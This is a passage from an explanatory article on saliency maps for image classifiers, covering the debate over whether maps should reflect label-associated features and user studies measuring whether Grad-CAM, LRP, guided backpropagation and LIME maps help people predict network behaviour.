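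The opposing view is that a map should describe the model's calculation. If the network subtracts the watermark, its output depends on the watermark, so a map that left the watermark out would be unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms fit this view because they don't involve the labels.

The association requirement also concerns the whole dataset, so a network and one photograph aren't enough to check it. Meeting the requirement doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, either. Horses and source tags are both associated with the label "horse", and someone who knows the subject has to decide which one the classifier should use. Clark and colleagues accept this, and suggest combining the model with separate statistical tests of whether each feature is related to the label. If the model uses a feature that is unrelated to the label, that feature is probably a suppressor.

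On either view, someone checking a classifier would edit the image to see whether the output depends on the feature, and count how often the feature appears in each class to see whether it correlates with the label. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the horse tag. Suppression is unlikely to explain most of the new results. The networks trained without watermarks could not have learned to cancel them, yet their maps marked the watermark most strongly.

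### Can people predict the network better with a map?

A map could still be useful if it helped people predict what a network will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse. They could study 12 similar training images and the network's result for each. Half also saw LRP maps of these training images, but not of the photograph itself.

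Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's class scores had no significant effect. The network gave the label to ten of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did not know this proportion, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network.

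Participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues were worst at predicting the network's mistakes, and got less than half of those answers right. This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to find faults, although the researchers caution that their study was not designed to compare the different kinds of result.

The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants with maps named features that a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, in 83.9% of their mentions. The figure was 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned colour or background. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting. If so, people with maps would be even less likely to suspect a shortcut like the blurred background.

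### Mathematical scores and human understanding

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on both mathematical scores and human performance. Each of 166 technology graduates saw maps from one method, three for each of 12 ImageNet classes. They estimated how accurately a ResNet-50 classified images of each class, then predicted which of six further images it would get right.

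The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, the share of wrong predictions, and three of the seven mathematical scores. The last column is the share of the map's total importance that fell inside a box around the object.

| Method | Error of estimate | Wrong predictions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
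| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 0.127 | 0.901 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 0.069 | 0.850 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 0.128 | 0.874 | 0.41 |

Participants estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven scores, even though it is insensitive to the upper layers. Participants trusted all three kinds of map about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so it was not possible to tell from their opinions which maps helped most.

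Kares and colleagues also checked whether people judged classes more accurately when the maps for those classes scored better. Of 21 comparisons, one for each combination of score and method, five showed a significant relationship in the expected direction and seven in the opposite direction. For guided backpropagation and LIME, people's estimates were more accurate on classes with better deletion scores. But for Grad-CAM and LIME, their estimates were more accurate on classes whose maps were less stable under small changes to the image.

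With only 12 classes, some of these relationships may reflect the particular classes and not the maps. The differences between the methods are small, about two or three percentage points. People did slightly better with Grad-CAM than with the alternatives, but every participant saw maps, so the study can't show whether any of the maps was better than none.
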